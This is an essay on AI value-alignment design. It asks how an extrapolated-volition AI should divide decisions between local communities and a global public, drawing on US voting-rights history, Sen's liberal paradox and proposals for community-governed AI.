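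The best argument for a local public to accept an allocation made by everyone else is that everyone lives somewhere. People who want to run their own town have a reason to support a general rule that lets every town run itself, and a global base would probably adopt one. Yudkowsky says he will delete people's names from any advice they give him about the AI before he reads it. Under this test, a town could argue that towns should control their own harbours, but not that it alone should, and a global majority could not single out a town it disliked.

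Even a rule without names may give little protection to an unusual place. Suppose there are 1,000 islands, and one of them will turn out to have the best site for launching rockets. Taking over that island's coast would be worth 1 to each of the other islands and would cost the island 500. An island that doesn't yet know which one it is expects from a rule that allows this

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500 = 0.499

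which is more than it gets from a rule that forbids it. So the islands might all agree to allow it if they cared only about the average. The one that lost its coast could fairly say that it never took this bet, and that the AI had only calculated that it would have. Compensation would help. If each of the others paid 0.6, the island would receive 599.4, and everyone would come out ahead. But that works only if the islanders would accept payment for their coast.

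The German judges could point to an act of parliament in which Germany had agreed to the treaties, but no local public has agreed to a global base. Defenders of a global base can reply that hardly anyone agreed to the existing borders either, and that armies drew many of them. This weakens a local public's claim to the final say, but doesn't give everyone else that claim.

Delegation also raises the question of whether the global base can take a decision back. The United Kingdom set up a Scottish Parliament in 1998, but Westminster kept the power to legislate on anything it had delegated. By convention it doesn't normally do so without Scottish consent. In 2020 it passed the Internal Market Act although the Scottish and Welsh parliaments had refused consent. A local public under a revocable delegation would depend on the global base showing similar restraint, but if the delegation could never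 be revoked, nobody could correct a mistake in it.

A middle course would borrow from Honeywell. The global base could take back a question only if the local public had clearly gone beyond its sphere, and in a way that mattered beyond a single decision. It would have to ask for the local public's reasons first and tolerate some mistakes. The actual residents, rather than a model of them, could suspend the transfer for three months while they examined the AI's case for it. This is probably the most workable of the designs, since neither side would have to concede final authority in principle. Its obvious weakness is that a local majority could use those three months as the Polish government used K 3/21, to stop outsiders from interfering with its treatment of people under its rule.

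## Jim Crow and national limits on local majorities

Under Jim Crow, from the 1890s to the 1960s, southern US states stopped most of their Black citizens from voting and segregated schools, trains and hospitals. The system lasted so long partly because each state ran its own elections. The usual protection for people whom a local public mistreats is a rights floor, a minimum set of protections that no public may override, even within its own sphere. The national government eventually enforced one in the South, so there is evidence of what it achieved and how it weakened.

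### Why small units oppress more easily

James Madison, defending the proposed US constitution in *Federalist 10* (1787), expected oppression to be more common in small societies. He argued that a small society has fewer parties and interests, so one of them is more likely to have a majority, and the members of that majority live close enough to act together. He thought a "rage for paper money" or for cancelling debts could spread through a county more easily than a state, and a state more easily than the Union.

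Chance alone produces some of this effect. Suppose 40% of a country belongs to one faction, and the country chooses its local councils by lot. The faction will have a majority on about 32% of five-member councils, but on only about 2% of 101-member councils. Real factions also cluster geographically, which makes local majorities more common.

The political scientist William Riker applied a similar idea to American history in *Federalism* (1964). He argued that the main beneficiaries of the states' independence had been southern whites, who were free to oppress Black people, and that anyone who disapproved of racism should disapprove of federalism. This slightly overstates the case, since the federal government segregated its own army until after the Second World War. But the states were mainly responsible for keeping Black people from voting.

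### Rules that never mentioned race

The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbids states from denying anyone the vote because of race, so southern states introduced rules that didn't mention race, such as poll taxes, literacy tests, property requirements and tests of "good character", and left local officials to apply them. A registrar could ask a white farmer to read one easy sentence and a Black teacher to interpret a clause of the state constitution. As a result, the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904, according to Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in the Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

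The whites who governed Mississippi in 1900 were a minority of its population, which was nearly 59% Black. They were a majority only of the voters they had allowed to register, so Madison's worry about majorities does not quite fit this case.

Congress passed laws in 1957, 1960 and 1964 that let the federal government sue over discrimination in voting. When a court banned one discriminatory practice, officials switched to another. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 therefore suspended literacy tests across much of the South and sent federal examiners to register voters. It also required places with a record of discrimination to get federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing any voting rule. They had to show that the change was not discriminatory in purpose or effect, which put the burden of proof on the smaller unit.

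According to the US Commission on Civil Rights, Black voter registration in Mississippi rose from 6.7% before the Voting Rights Act to 59.8% in 1967. Officials had kept Black registration low for decades, and two years of national enforcement reversed most of the effect.

Billings, Braun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout* that a formula determined which places were subject to preclearance. The formula was based on whether a place had used a literacy test or similar device, and whether fewer than half its adults had registered or voted in 1964. It makes sense to select places where discrimination is common, because preclearance then interferes much less with honest local government for each discriminatory change it blocks. Suppose a reviewer blocks 90% of discriminatory changes and, by mistake, 5% of harmless ones. If one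 change in fifty is discriminatory, the reviewer blocks 18 discriminatory changes and 49 harmless ones out of every 1,000 proposed. If one in five is discriminatory, the reviewer blocks 180 discriminatory changes and 40 harmless ones. Selecting places this way requires up-to-date evidence of where discrimination is common.

### Shelby County and Callais

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the coverage formula, which relied on data from 1972 or earlier. This ended preclearance almost everywhere. The Brennan Center's *Racial Turnout Gap Grew in Jurisdictions Previously Covered* quotes Chief Justice Roberts's observation that Black turnout had overtaken white turnout in five of the six states the Act originally covered. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that ending preclearance was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.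 Within a day of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that preclearance had blocked.

Researchers disagree about how much turnout changed. Morris and Miller (2025), in *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap*, used nearly a billion voter records to compare counties that had been subject to preclearance with similar counties that had not. Between 2012 and 2022, the gap between white and Black turnout grew by 11 percentage points in the covered counties and by 6 in the others, according to a report carried by WUFT (2024), a Florida broadcaster. The effect was strongest in counties where the federal government had previously blocked a change to voting rules, as one would expect if preclearance had been preventing changes that widen the gap.

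Billings and his colleagues found a much smaller effect, a fall of about one point in Black turnout relative to white turnout. But they studied only registered voters, so they could not count people who had dropped off the rolls, and their data stopped in 2018. They also describe two studies that found no fall, perhaps because new restrictions made some people angry enough to vote. The 2012 baseline is also unusual because Barack Obama was on the ballot. *Shelby County* probably widened the turnout gap, though by how much is uncertain.

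Section 2 of the Act also let voters anywhere sue over discriminatory rules, including electoral maps. To show how a map can discriminate, Kagan imagines a state with six districts. One is a circle in the middle whose residents are 90% Black and mostly vote Democratic. The other five are 90% white and mostly vote Republican. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and puts one in each of six new districts. If the old districts had equal populations, every new one is about 23% Black, so Black residents can still vote but can no longer elect the candidates they prefer.

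On 29 April 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Callais* that Section 2 applies only where the evidence strongly suggests that a state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Challengers must produce a map, drawn without considering race, that serves the state's political goals equally well. They must also show that party loyalty doesn't explain why Black and white residents vote differently. In Kagan's example, the legislature could defend its map by saying that it wanted six Republican seats, a goal federal law allows. She calls the new standard "well-nigh impossible" to meet.

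Justice Alito, for the majority, reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination, and that the old approach pushed states into sorting voters by race. Louisiana had done this to create a second majority-Black district, which stretched some 250 miles. He has a point, since nobody can protect minority districts without counting voters by race. His evidence that these districts no longer needed protection is weaker. He wrote that Black turnout had exceeded white turnout in two of the last five presidential elections. *SCOTUS used faulty racial voter turnout data to shred Voting Rights Act*, published by the advocacy site Democracy Docket, reports that the calculation included adults who weren't eligible to vote.

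Louisiana's governor suspended the state's US House primaries so that legislators could draw a new map, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case*. In Mississippi, Black voters had won a case that was supposed to bring special elections for the state supreme court under fairer maps, but *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that *Callais* undid that victory.

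### When the national level enforced slavery

The national government has also been the oppressor. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a federal commissioner could send an alleged runaway to the South without a jury trial, and the accused could not testify. The commissioner earned $10 for sending someone into slavery and $5 for releasing them. Federal marshals could order bystanders to help, and anyone who sheltered a runaway risked six months in prison.

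Several northern states responded to the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 with laws that barred their officials from helping to enforce it or closed their jails to slave-catchers. In 1854 a crowd in Milwaukee freed Joshua Glover, who had escaped slavery in Missouri, and federal officers arrested Sherman Booth, an editor who had helped to gather the crowd. Wisconsin's supreme court declared the Act unconstitutional and released Booth. The US Supreme Court overruled the Wisconsin court in 1859.

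A designer could try to allow for both histories with a floor that lets the larger public forbid a smaller one to harm people, but never lets it demand help in harming them. This rule would have permitted the Voting Rights Act and blocked the Fugitive Slave Act. Slaveholders would have objected that blocking the second law violated their own rights, since the Constitution promised the return of escaped slaves. If the people who write a floor count such claims as rights, the floor can protect domination.

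### Santa Clara Pueblo

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a self-governing Native American people in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man. A 1939 Pueblo rule gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up in the Pueblo, but they couldn't vote there, inherit her home or count on staying after she died. She sued under a 1968 law that required tribal governments to give everyone equal protection.

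In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled seven to one that federal courts could not hear Julia Martinez's challenge to the Pueblo's membership rule. It did not decide whether the rule was fair. Congress had wanted to protect tribal self-government as well as individual rights, and the Court reasoned that outside judges could seriously damage self-government by deciding such disputes. Membership is especially sensitive because whoever controls it decides who the people are.

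In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of claim a group can make. An external protection shields the group from decisions by outsiders, as when a tribe stops outsiders from buying up its land. An internal restriction limits what the group's own members may do, as when a tribe punishes someone for changing religion. Kymlicka supports many external protections and opposes internal restrictions, but he doubts that a national court should usually force a self-governing minority to drop such restrictions. He would make exceptions for gross abuses such as slavery.

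The 1939 rule fits both descriptions. The Pueblo adopted it when more members were marrying outsiders, and it limited how many people would share scarce land. It also treated Martinez worse than her brothers. A floor requiring equal membership would have helped her, but it would have let outsiders decide who belonged to the Pueblo, which had already lost much of its land to them.

### Limits on outcomes

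The simplest floor for an AI is a list of results it won't bring about for any public, however much that public's extrapolated members want them. The list might include killing, enslaving, taking away the vote and preventing people from leaving.

The wording matters because a ban on rules that mention race would have allowed every device Louisiana used, while a limit on how far one group's registration may fall would soon have been breached. An AI might be able to tell whether legislators had racial or partisan motives, which judges have to infer. But the residents of Kagan's circle lose their representative whatever the motive, so a floor that protects them has to be based on effects.

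A list also restricts only the AI's own actions. Mississippi's registrars kept Black citizens from voting without any AI, so one that merely refused to help them would have changed nothing. If the AI has to step in, it needs power over the local public, and a list written in 1850 might have required it to use that power to capture people escaping slavery. As a middle course modelled on preclearance, the AI could delay suspicious changes to voting rules until people outside the local majority have reviewed them. This would protect existing rights but do little for people who never had any.

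### Removing some wishes from the base

A designer could remove the wishes that lead to the worst results instead of limiting the results themselves. Arbital describes a procedure for this, Fallback-CEV, as a response to what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90% of humanity, even on reflection, would happily create artificial people and hurt them. The combined idealised wishes of everyone alive would then support something that the AI's builders think monstrous.

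1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive, and removes any worry its models have about the check to come, so that the check can't influence the answer.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They may approve or reject the first result but not edit it. They must judge only whether it is too horrible to allow, not whether they might get something better by rejecting it.
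3. If they approve, the AI carries out the first result.
4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards those parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's wishes nor care about their welfare.
5. The contributors vote on the new result under the same conditions. If they approve, the AI carries it out. If not, it shuts down safely and people think again.

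The filter is meant to be self-justifying, because someone who thinks it acceptable to ignore others has little basis to object when they ignore that part of him.

A harder case for the filter is a southern town where, say, 5,500 of the 10,000 residents want to ban the Black residents from voting. If the AI discarded all 5,500 wishes, the ban would have no support. But many segregationists cared a good deal about other white people, and some said they cared about Black people too. If that counts as caring about others, the filter might remove only 500 wishes, and the ban would still pass by 5,000 to 4,500. To stop it, the filter would have to require concern for everyone, and the AI would have to decide what counts as concern.

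The contributors' vote would not have helped. Only one of the 134 delegates to Mississippi's 1890 convention, which wrote the state's literacy test, was Black. If these delegates had been the contributors, they would have approved the test. Arbital's example assumes that the builders are the ones who object to cruelty.

### A guaranteed right to leave

About six million Black southerners left the South between 1910 and 1970. Many were escaping violence and low wages. Some southern towns tried to keep them by arresting recruiters from northern employers. Those who moved to Chicago and Detroit could vote there, which gave northern politicians a reason to support civil rights in the South.

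A right to leave protects people only from harms greater than the harm of leaving. If moving away would do a family 30 units of harm, counting the loss of their home, work and friends, a town can impose any harm below 30 without losing them. An AI that found the family a job and paid for the move might reduce the harm of moving to 10, and the town would have to treat them better or see them go. Unlike the other two devices, a right to leave doesn't require anyone to draw up a list of wrongs or judge people's characters.

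A guarantee of exit has gaps, though. Martinez wanted her children to belong to the Pueblo, and no payment could give them that somewhere else. Young children can't decide to leave, and adults who have never heard of another way to live may not think of it. People who leave also need another community to take them in. The Fugitive Slave Act made the northern states unsafe for people who had escaped slavery, and many had to go on to Canada. Guaranteeing exit therefore also means requiring every other public to take people in, and an AI would have to enforce that duty against publics that wanted to close their borders.

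### Whether extrapolation would end local oppression

A defender of local publics might say that an AI following extrapolated volition would need none of these devices, because Jim Crow rested on false beliefs about race that people would have dropped if they had known more. In 1942 only 2% of white southerners approved of white and Black children attending the same schools, but by 1963 about 30% did. More facts and arguments might have sped up this change.

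But false beliefs were only part of the problem. Landowners profited from workers who couldn't vote for better schools or wages, and, like the directors at Tulare Lake, they would still have had that interest however much they learned. If the AI modelled white southerners growing up only among themselves, they might reflect for a very long time without ever having to answer a Black neighbour as an equal.

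A community could also use AI to shield its values from challenge indefinitely. In 1955 a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, interrupted a national programme featuring the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall and put up a sign blaming cable trouble. The station couldn't stop its viewers from travelling or reading other news, and a federal court eventually ordered the removal of its licence. An AI tutor that raised every child in a town could shield local values far more thoroughly, by answering each doubt as it arose and steering conversations away from outsiders.

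Extrapolation should in principle get past such a shield, because it supplies the missing arguments. But the real residents would find the result baffling. In Yudkowsky's terms, it would be at a long distance from them, and they would probably conclude that the AI was broken. If they controlled it, they could tell it to follow their present wishes instead. The defender's argument works only if someone outside the town sets a rights floor by guaranteeing that the AI uses true information and exposes the modelled residents to other people.

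### Who writes the floor

No single group seems safe to trust with writing the floor. The white voters of Mississippi would have written a floor that permitted Jim Crow, and Congress in 1850 wrote one that protected slaveholders. Judges can narrow a floor that legislators wrote, as they did in *Shelby County* and *Callais*. Kymlicka reports that some Native American leaders would accept review by international tribunals but not by the courts of the country that conquered them. Outside judges seem more acceptable when they don't come from an old opponent, but a local court may still dispute their authority, as the German and Polish courts did.

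One improvement would be to make protections easier to add than to remove, and to require the consent of the people who would lose a protection before removing it. Louisiana could have identified 130,000 such people from its electoral rolls in 1896. The AI could consult the extrapolated wishes of the people affected, but it should also ask them directly, in case its model of them is wrong.

This rule would not have helped Martinez, because she had no equal right to lose, but once the Pueblo's women had gained that right, they could have used the rule to keep it. The rule would have done the most harm in 1850, when slaveholders could have demanded a veto over any change to the law on runaway slaves. To prevent that, the veto has to cover only claims over a person's own life, such as their vote, their body and their freedom to leave, and not claims over other people's lives.

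## Two towns with linked decisions

The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that letting people control their own lives, and towns their own affairs, can conflict with something that everybody wants.

His best-known example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which many readers then considered pornographic. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would like to read it, but would like even more to make the prude read it. If each decides for himself whether to read the book, the neighbour reads it and the prude doesn't, although both would have preferred the prude to read it instead.

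### A beach that nobody can place

Suppose a region will license at most one nude beach, in either the town of North or the town of South. The towns are a hundred kilometres apart, so nobody in one can see the other's bathers. Everyone in North thinks nude bathing is indecent, but they would rather have the beach themselves and supervise it strictly than let South enjoy it. Everyone in South would like to have the beach, but they would be even happier if their disapproving neighbours ran it.

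| Town | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Neither | North | South |
| South | North | South | Neither |

Each town decides whether to have its own beach. North prefers no beach to one in North, so "neither" beats "North". South prefers a beach in South to none, so "South" beats "neither". But both towns would rather have the beach in North than in South, so "North" beats "South". These comparisons form a cycle, so every outcome loses to another.

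Sen's theorem shows that no method of turning people's rankings into a choice can handle every possible set of rankings, follow every unanimous preference and also let at least two people each have the final say over one pair of outcomes. Batra and Pattanaik (1972), in *On some suggestions for having non-binary social choice functions*, extended this to groups. Their condition of "minimal federalism" requires only a very modest form of self-government, in which each of two groups with no members in common has the final say over one pair of outcomes whenever its members all agree.

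Lissowski (2007), in *Paradoksy liberalizmu i federalizmu*, points out that their result holds even where opinions follow a fairly orderly pattern, as they do in the two towns. If the outcomes are lined up as neither, North, South, each town has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Majority voting usually gives consistent results when opinions have this shape, so the cycle doesn't come from chaotic opinions.

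This happens because both towns have meddlesome preferences that are stronger than their preferences about their own affairs. North dislikes having a beach at home but dislikes a beach in South more. South wants a beach at home but wants one in North even more. Both therefore prefer a beach in North to one in South, North because it wants to protect South's morals and South because it wants to embarrass North.

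A single tolerant resident would break the cycle. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, prove that rights and unanimity are compatible if at least one person either has no view about other people's affairs or adopts those people's own views. Almost any real town has such a resident, so the strict paradox must be rare. But CEV requires only broad agreement, not unanimity. If 99% of both towns wanted the beach in North, one tolerant resident would make no difference. An AI that requires less agreement before it acts will more often find agreement that conflicts with local control.

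### Four ways out

One solution is to ignore meddlesome preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what someone has or does, from external preferences, about what others should have or do. He argued that counting external preferences lets some people count twice, once for their own share and again for their views on everyone else's. Without external preferences, North wants no beach in North, South wants one in South, and neither cares what the other does. South then gets the beach, which conflicts with nobody's remaining preferences. The economist Peter Hammond suggested correcting people's preferences in a similar way. Lissowski reports that Hammond later proved that if nobody has preferences about matters that belong to someone else, acting on what people jointly want never overrides anyone's rights.

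But this also discards good wishes. North's residents may want South to vaccinate its children or stop beating prisoners, and these wishes are external too. Personal and external preferences also mix. Someone from North who used to spend every summer in South, and now stays away because of the beach, has lost a holiday, which is a personal loss even though it comes from the same disgust.

A second escape lets people trade or give up their rights. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should waive a right when using it would lead to something they like less. North would refuse the beach in the hope that neither town would have one, but it foresees that South would then take it. Both towns prefer a beach in North to a beach in South, so North waives its right to refuse and accepts the beach.

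Now suppose the region drops its limit, so both towns can have a beach. North likes this outcome least and South likes it most. In the table, 4 is a town's favourite outcome and 1 is its least favourite, with North's score first.

| | South has no beach | South has a beach |
|---|---|---|
| North has no beach | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| North has a beach | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |

Whatever the other town does, North does better without a beach and South does better with one. If each town decides alone, they get 2 each, but they could get 3 each by agreeing that only North will have a beach. As Lissowski notes, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Several theorists therefore argued that rights are harmless because the parties can sign a contract. Sen replied that they might never sign it, and that each would have a strong reason to break it.

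An AI could enforce the contract, but it would have to keep South's bathers dressed and North's beach open, against the wishes of each town's residents. Letting towns trade rights also rewards threats. South could announce a beach it didn't want and then demand something from North in return for cancelling it, much as the 1% who wanted a hell for everyone else could demand something in return for giving it up under the lottery version of CEV.

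Dietrich and List report that Sen was willing to give up unanimity. South would then get its beach, although everyone in both towns would rather it were in North. A defender of this approach can say that an agreement deserves less respect when it rests on a wish to control or humiliate the neighbours. Giving up unanimity is a bigger problem for an AI than for a government, because CEV gets its authority from what people would agree on, and here the AI would have to ignore the only thing everyone agrees on.

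The remaining option is to weaken the rights. Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, describe a version in which a person has the final say only if the choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. This rule works well for factory smoke. For the beach, someone has to decide whether North's horror counts as such an externality. If it does, South loses control of its beach because people in North are easily shocked.

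Giving up unanimity seems the best of these options for a nude beach. South gets something it wants, North doesn't have to run something it hates, and the AI doesn't have to police a bargain. Giving up unanimity would be much worse if South were doing something cruel.

### A dam and a flood wall

Decisions can also conflict when nobody meddles, because the best answer to one question depends on the answer to another. Suppose a valley can protect itself from floods with a dam upstream, a wall downstream or both. Of five residents, two want only the dam, two want only the wall, and one wants both. If they vote on the projects separately, each passes by three votes to two. The valley pays for both, although four of the five residents want only one.

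*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that with three questions, the winning combination can receive fewer votes than any other. In the simplest case, where it only ties for the fewest, three residents vote on a dam, a wall and a pumping station, and each wants a different two of the three. Every project passes by two votes to one, so the valley builds all three, although nobody voted for that combination. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) adds that every combination close to the winning one can also have no votes.

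Something similar happens in real votes. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though only 18% of members voted for both. Brams and colleagues also examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when Californians voted on 28 propositions. No voter had chosen the winning side on all 28, which is unsurprising because there are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions. The votes on three related proposals to borrow money for environmental projects are more telling. About 26% of voters supported all three and 25% opposed all three, but fewer than 6% voted for the winning combination of two acceptances and one rejection.

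A combination that gets no votes may still be many people's second choice. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people vote on whole combinations, either by approving as many as they like or by ranking them. They admit that this becomes a burden with more than about eight combinations. An AI that models people's wishes could compare far more. So if one public decides every question, the AI can avoid most of these mistakes by considering the questions together.

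An assignment rule makes this harder, because it may let the upstream town decide on the dam and the downstream town decide on the wall. Suppose a flood would hurt both towns, because many upstream residents work in the factories downstream. Each town is willing to build if the other doesn't, but neither wants to pay for a second defence. The AI therefore can't tell what either town wants until it knows whether the other will build. If it assumes in each case that the other town won't build, it builds both defences, and if it assumes that the other town will, it builds neither and the valley floods.

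The AI could take the questions one at a time, but the order would determine who pays. If the upstream town decides first, it will refuse the dam, knowing that the downstream town will then have to build a wall. If the downstream town decides first, the upstream town will pay for the dam.

Combining the two towns into one public for flood defences would solve this. But someone has to decide which questions belong together, and the dam also affects the price of electricity and the money left for schools. If every link counts, the combined public keeps growing, just as it does when every spillover counts. A designer could combine questions only when answering them separately would lead to a much worse result, such as a flooded valley.

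Some linked decisions have no stable answer. Suppose each town holds a weekly market on either Saturday or Sunday. North wants the same day as South to share the crowds, and South wants a different day to avoid the competition. If the days match, South wants to move, and if they differ, North does. Lissowski describes the same structure with a conformist and a nonconformist choosing shirt colours. The towns' rights to choose their own days conflict even without a rule about unanimity. Knowing more about the towns doesn't help, because neither is mistaken about anything. The AI would have to toss a coin, let the towns take turns or make them decide jointly.

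### What extrapolation changes

Extrapolation does solve the problem when people disagree only because they know different things. Dietrich and List give the example of a committee in which half the members decide whether carbon dioxide emissions have passed a critical threshold, and the other half decide whether passing it would cause global warming. The first half finds that emissions have passed the threshold but doesn't believe that this would cause warming. The second half finds that it would but doesn't believe that emissions have passed the threshold. The committee accepts both findings, which together imply that warming will happen, yet every member rejects that conclusion. If all the members had all the evidence, and it was clear enough, they would accept both findings and the conclusion.

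Herring crews and marine engineers who shared a decision about a wind farm could have the same problem, since each group might know only its own part of the question. An AI that extrapolated both groups' wishes would remove that problem. The dispute over the beach is different, because North and South can already know everything relevant to it.

More reflection might still soften their preferences. North's residents might learn that nude bathers mostly read and sunbathe, and stop minding them. South's residents might tire of the joke. Either change would be enough to end the towns' agreement that North should have the beach.

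South might not want its freedom to depend on North's predicted tolerance. If South keeps its beach only because the AI predicts that North would become tolerant, South could lose it when the AI updates its model of North. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, people are unfree if they can do as they like only because someone more powerful happens to allow it. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this account runs into a version of Sen's paradox too, and that it can't easily escape by assuming suitable preferences.

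Fuller knowledge can also make people care more about what happens elsewhere. In 1788 British campaigners published a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, showing how tightly its captives were packed. Most of those who saw it had never met an enslaved person, and many later signed petitions against the trade. Learning more made them want more control over what other people did. It would be odd for an AI to treat this as a failure of reflection.

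### Distaste and claims of wrong

North's residents might object to South's beach because they can't bear to think about it, or because they believe its owners exploit the teenagers who work there. The first objection is about the residents' own feelings, but the second is about the teenagers and would still matter if nobody in North felt any distress.

An AI that extrapolates people's wishes could separate these objections better than a court, since it can consider what would change each person's mind. If North's residents learned that the teenagers were well paid and free to leave, those who had worried about exploitation would stop objecting, while those who had only used it as an argument would find another argument. Many people would have both motives and might not know which was stronger, like Arbital's campaigner against green shoes.

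The AI should also count the two kinds of objection differently. Dietrich and List note that when a question has a true or false answer, the choice between respecting experts' rights and following everyone's shared judgment depends partly on which is more likely to be right. When the question is who controls a private matter, the choice depends on how much liberty is worth. The claim that South exploits its teenagers is partly factual, so the AI can treat it as evidence to investigate. One objector is enough if the claim is true, and the number of objectors has no bearing on whether it is. Distaste shouldn't count at all, however many people share it.

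The AI could start its investigation by asking the teenagers, the supposed victims, whether they object. It could also model what they would say if they knew their alternatives and didn't fear losing their jobs. If they objected, North would have raised a real complaint on their behalf, and the rights floor might already cover it. If they didn't, North would have few arguments left. This resembles the proposal to give each person a meaningful influence over preferences that refer to her.

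This works less well when the supposed victim can't speak. Suppose South replaces the beach with dogfights, and only people in North object. The dogs' wishes aren't in the base, because CEV starts with living humans only. A rule that excluded every meddlesome preference would exclude North's objections, leaving no preferences that protect the dogs.

Facts may not settle the matter either, since both towns could agree about how much the dogs suffer and still disagree about whether the suffering matters more than the spectators' enjoyment. Other objectors claim to speak for an embryo, or for God, and in those cases the two sides disagree about whether there is a victim at all. If people still disagree after extrapolation, the designer has to choose between leaving the decision to South and letting outsiders intervene. Intervening for the dogs would also give South a reason to ask about North's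 pig farms, and South might well have the stronger complaint.

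## Proposals for AI systems that answer to communities

If North and South each had their own AI, South's might organise the dogfights because its residents wanted them, and North's might or might not have the authority to interfere. Several researchers have proposed AI systems that answer to particular communities, and engineers have built some of the parts. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) states a premise that most of these proposals share, which is that an AI is aligned well enough for some people to the detriment of others, and never simply with human values. Someone therefore has to decide whose interests count.

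The proposals differ in whether the AI should follow people's present wishes or extrapolated ones, and in whether their designs specify which community decides which question.

### Levels and clusters

Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, sort values into four levels: individuals and families, organisations, nations, and the world. The organisational level includes churches, companies, and state and local governments, so a town council is on the same level as Google.

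Hou and Green's main example is social media moderation. A company that ranks posts by how much attention they get may please its shareholders while harming its users. It may also obey American law and still do damage in Myanmar, where online disinformation fuelled attacks on a minority. Hou and Green want all four levels to agree, and compare misalignment to a water balloon that bulges at one level when squeezed at another. Federations have an easier task because they let the levels disagree and specify which one decides. Hou and Green have no such rule, and they concede that nobody can feasibly govern moderation worldwide. Their framework is based on people's present values.

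Sołoducha's *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* starts from CEV and proposes a "coherent, extrapolated and clustered volition". The clusters come from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that the site had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They grouped 130 countries by their average answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young over the old, for example, was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia.

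These are quick choices by volunteers, mostly young men, so they are far from what anyone would want after years of thought. The clusters also show who belongs together but not which cluster should decide. If a Japanese tourist's hired car loses its brakes in Berlin while a Colombian family is crossing the road, all three clusters have some claim to decide.

### Local stewards

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, have a more developed proposal. In the podcast *6-Pack of Care* (2025), they announced a book on how to build AI that helps people cooperate. The six "packs" are practices adapted from the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care, such as noticing what people need and listening when they say the help went wrong.

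Tang wants AI systems that each look after one place, practice or group, like a kami, which in Japanese Shinto can be the spirit of a single river or tree. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* describes such a system as "a humble yet adaptive presence within a polycentric system", and presents the approach as an addition to existing safety work. Designers would cap each kami's resources, give it an expiry date and require a new democratic decision before it took on anything else. Kami would settle matters locally where possible and escalate the rest through shared protocols. A larger system might bring several of them together temporarily, but it would have no lasting authority over them.

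This is subsidiarity, the closest thing to a general rule for assigning decisions in any of these proposals, but it doesn't define "necessary". Suppose a forest's kami approves logging on a steep slope, and the soil washes into a river that has its own kami. The two can disagree about whether the logging is a question about trees or about water.

Tang would follow people's present wishes, once they have talked to one another. Tang's evidence comes from Taiwan, where advertisements in 2024 used AI-generated celebrities to promote fraudulent investments. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang reports that the government sent 200,000 text messages at random, asking people what to do. It then brought together 447 citizens, who matched the population by age, education, region and occupation, to deliberate in groups of ten. Parliament passed new laws within months, and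 Tang writes that the scam advertisements had gone by 2025. This is encouraging for deliberation but is little evidence about local stewards, since the public was the whole country and a national parliament made the law.

Tang also has a reason not to extrapolate people's wishes. People who let an AI make every decision lose the ability to govern themselves, even if the decisions are good, just as nobody gets fit by sending a robot to the gym. On this view, even an AI that extrapolated a village's wishes perfectly would deprive the villagers of practice in governing themselves.

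### Designing for disagreement

In a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt, Joel Leibo and colleagues reject the "axiom of rational convergence", the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They expect disagreement to last, and want AI to follow the norms of each setting as communities adjust them. For example, an AI might swear in a comedy writers' room but not in a primary school. They also want many overlapping authorities of the kind Ostrom studied.

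This challenges CEV less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky's AI acts less often if people's idealised wishes never converge. Inaction is harmless when people disagree about jokes, but not when they disagree about a dam.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) builds on Leibo's work and argues that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. The team includes employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. Because people disagree about what a good life is, the paper proposes that communities write their own norms and add them to a general model. For example, a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online forum could elect a council to set its AI's personality. People who disliked the result could leave or make their own version. New arbitration services would look for compromises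 between AIs with different values.

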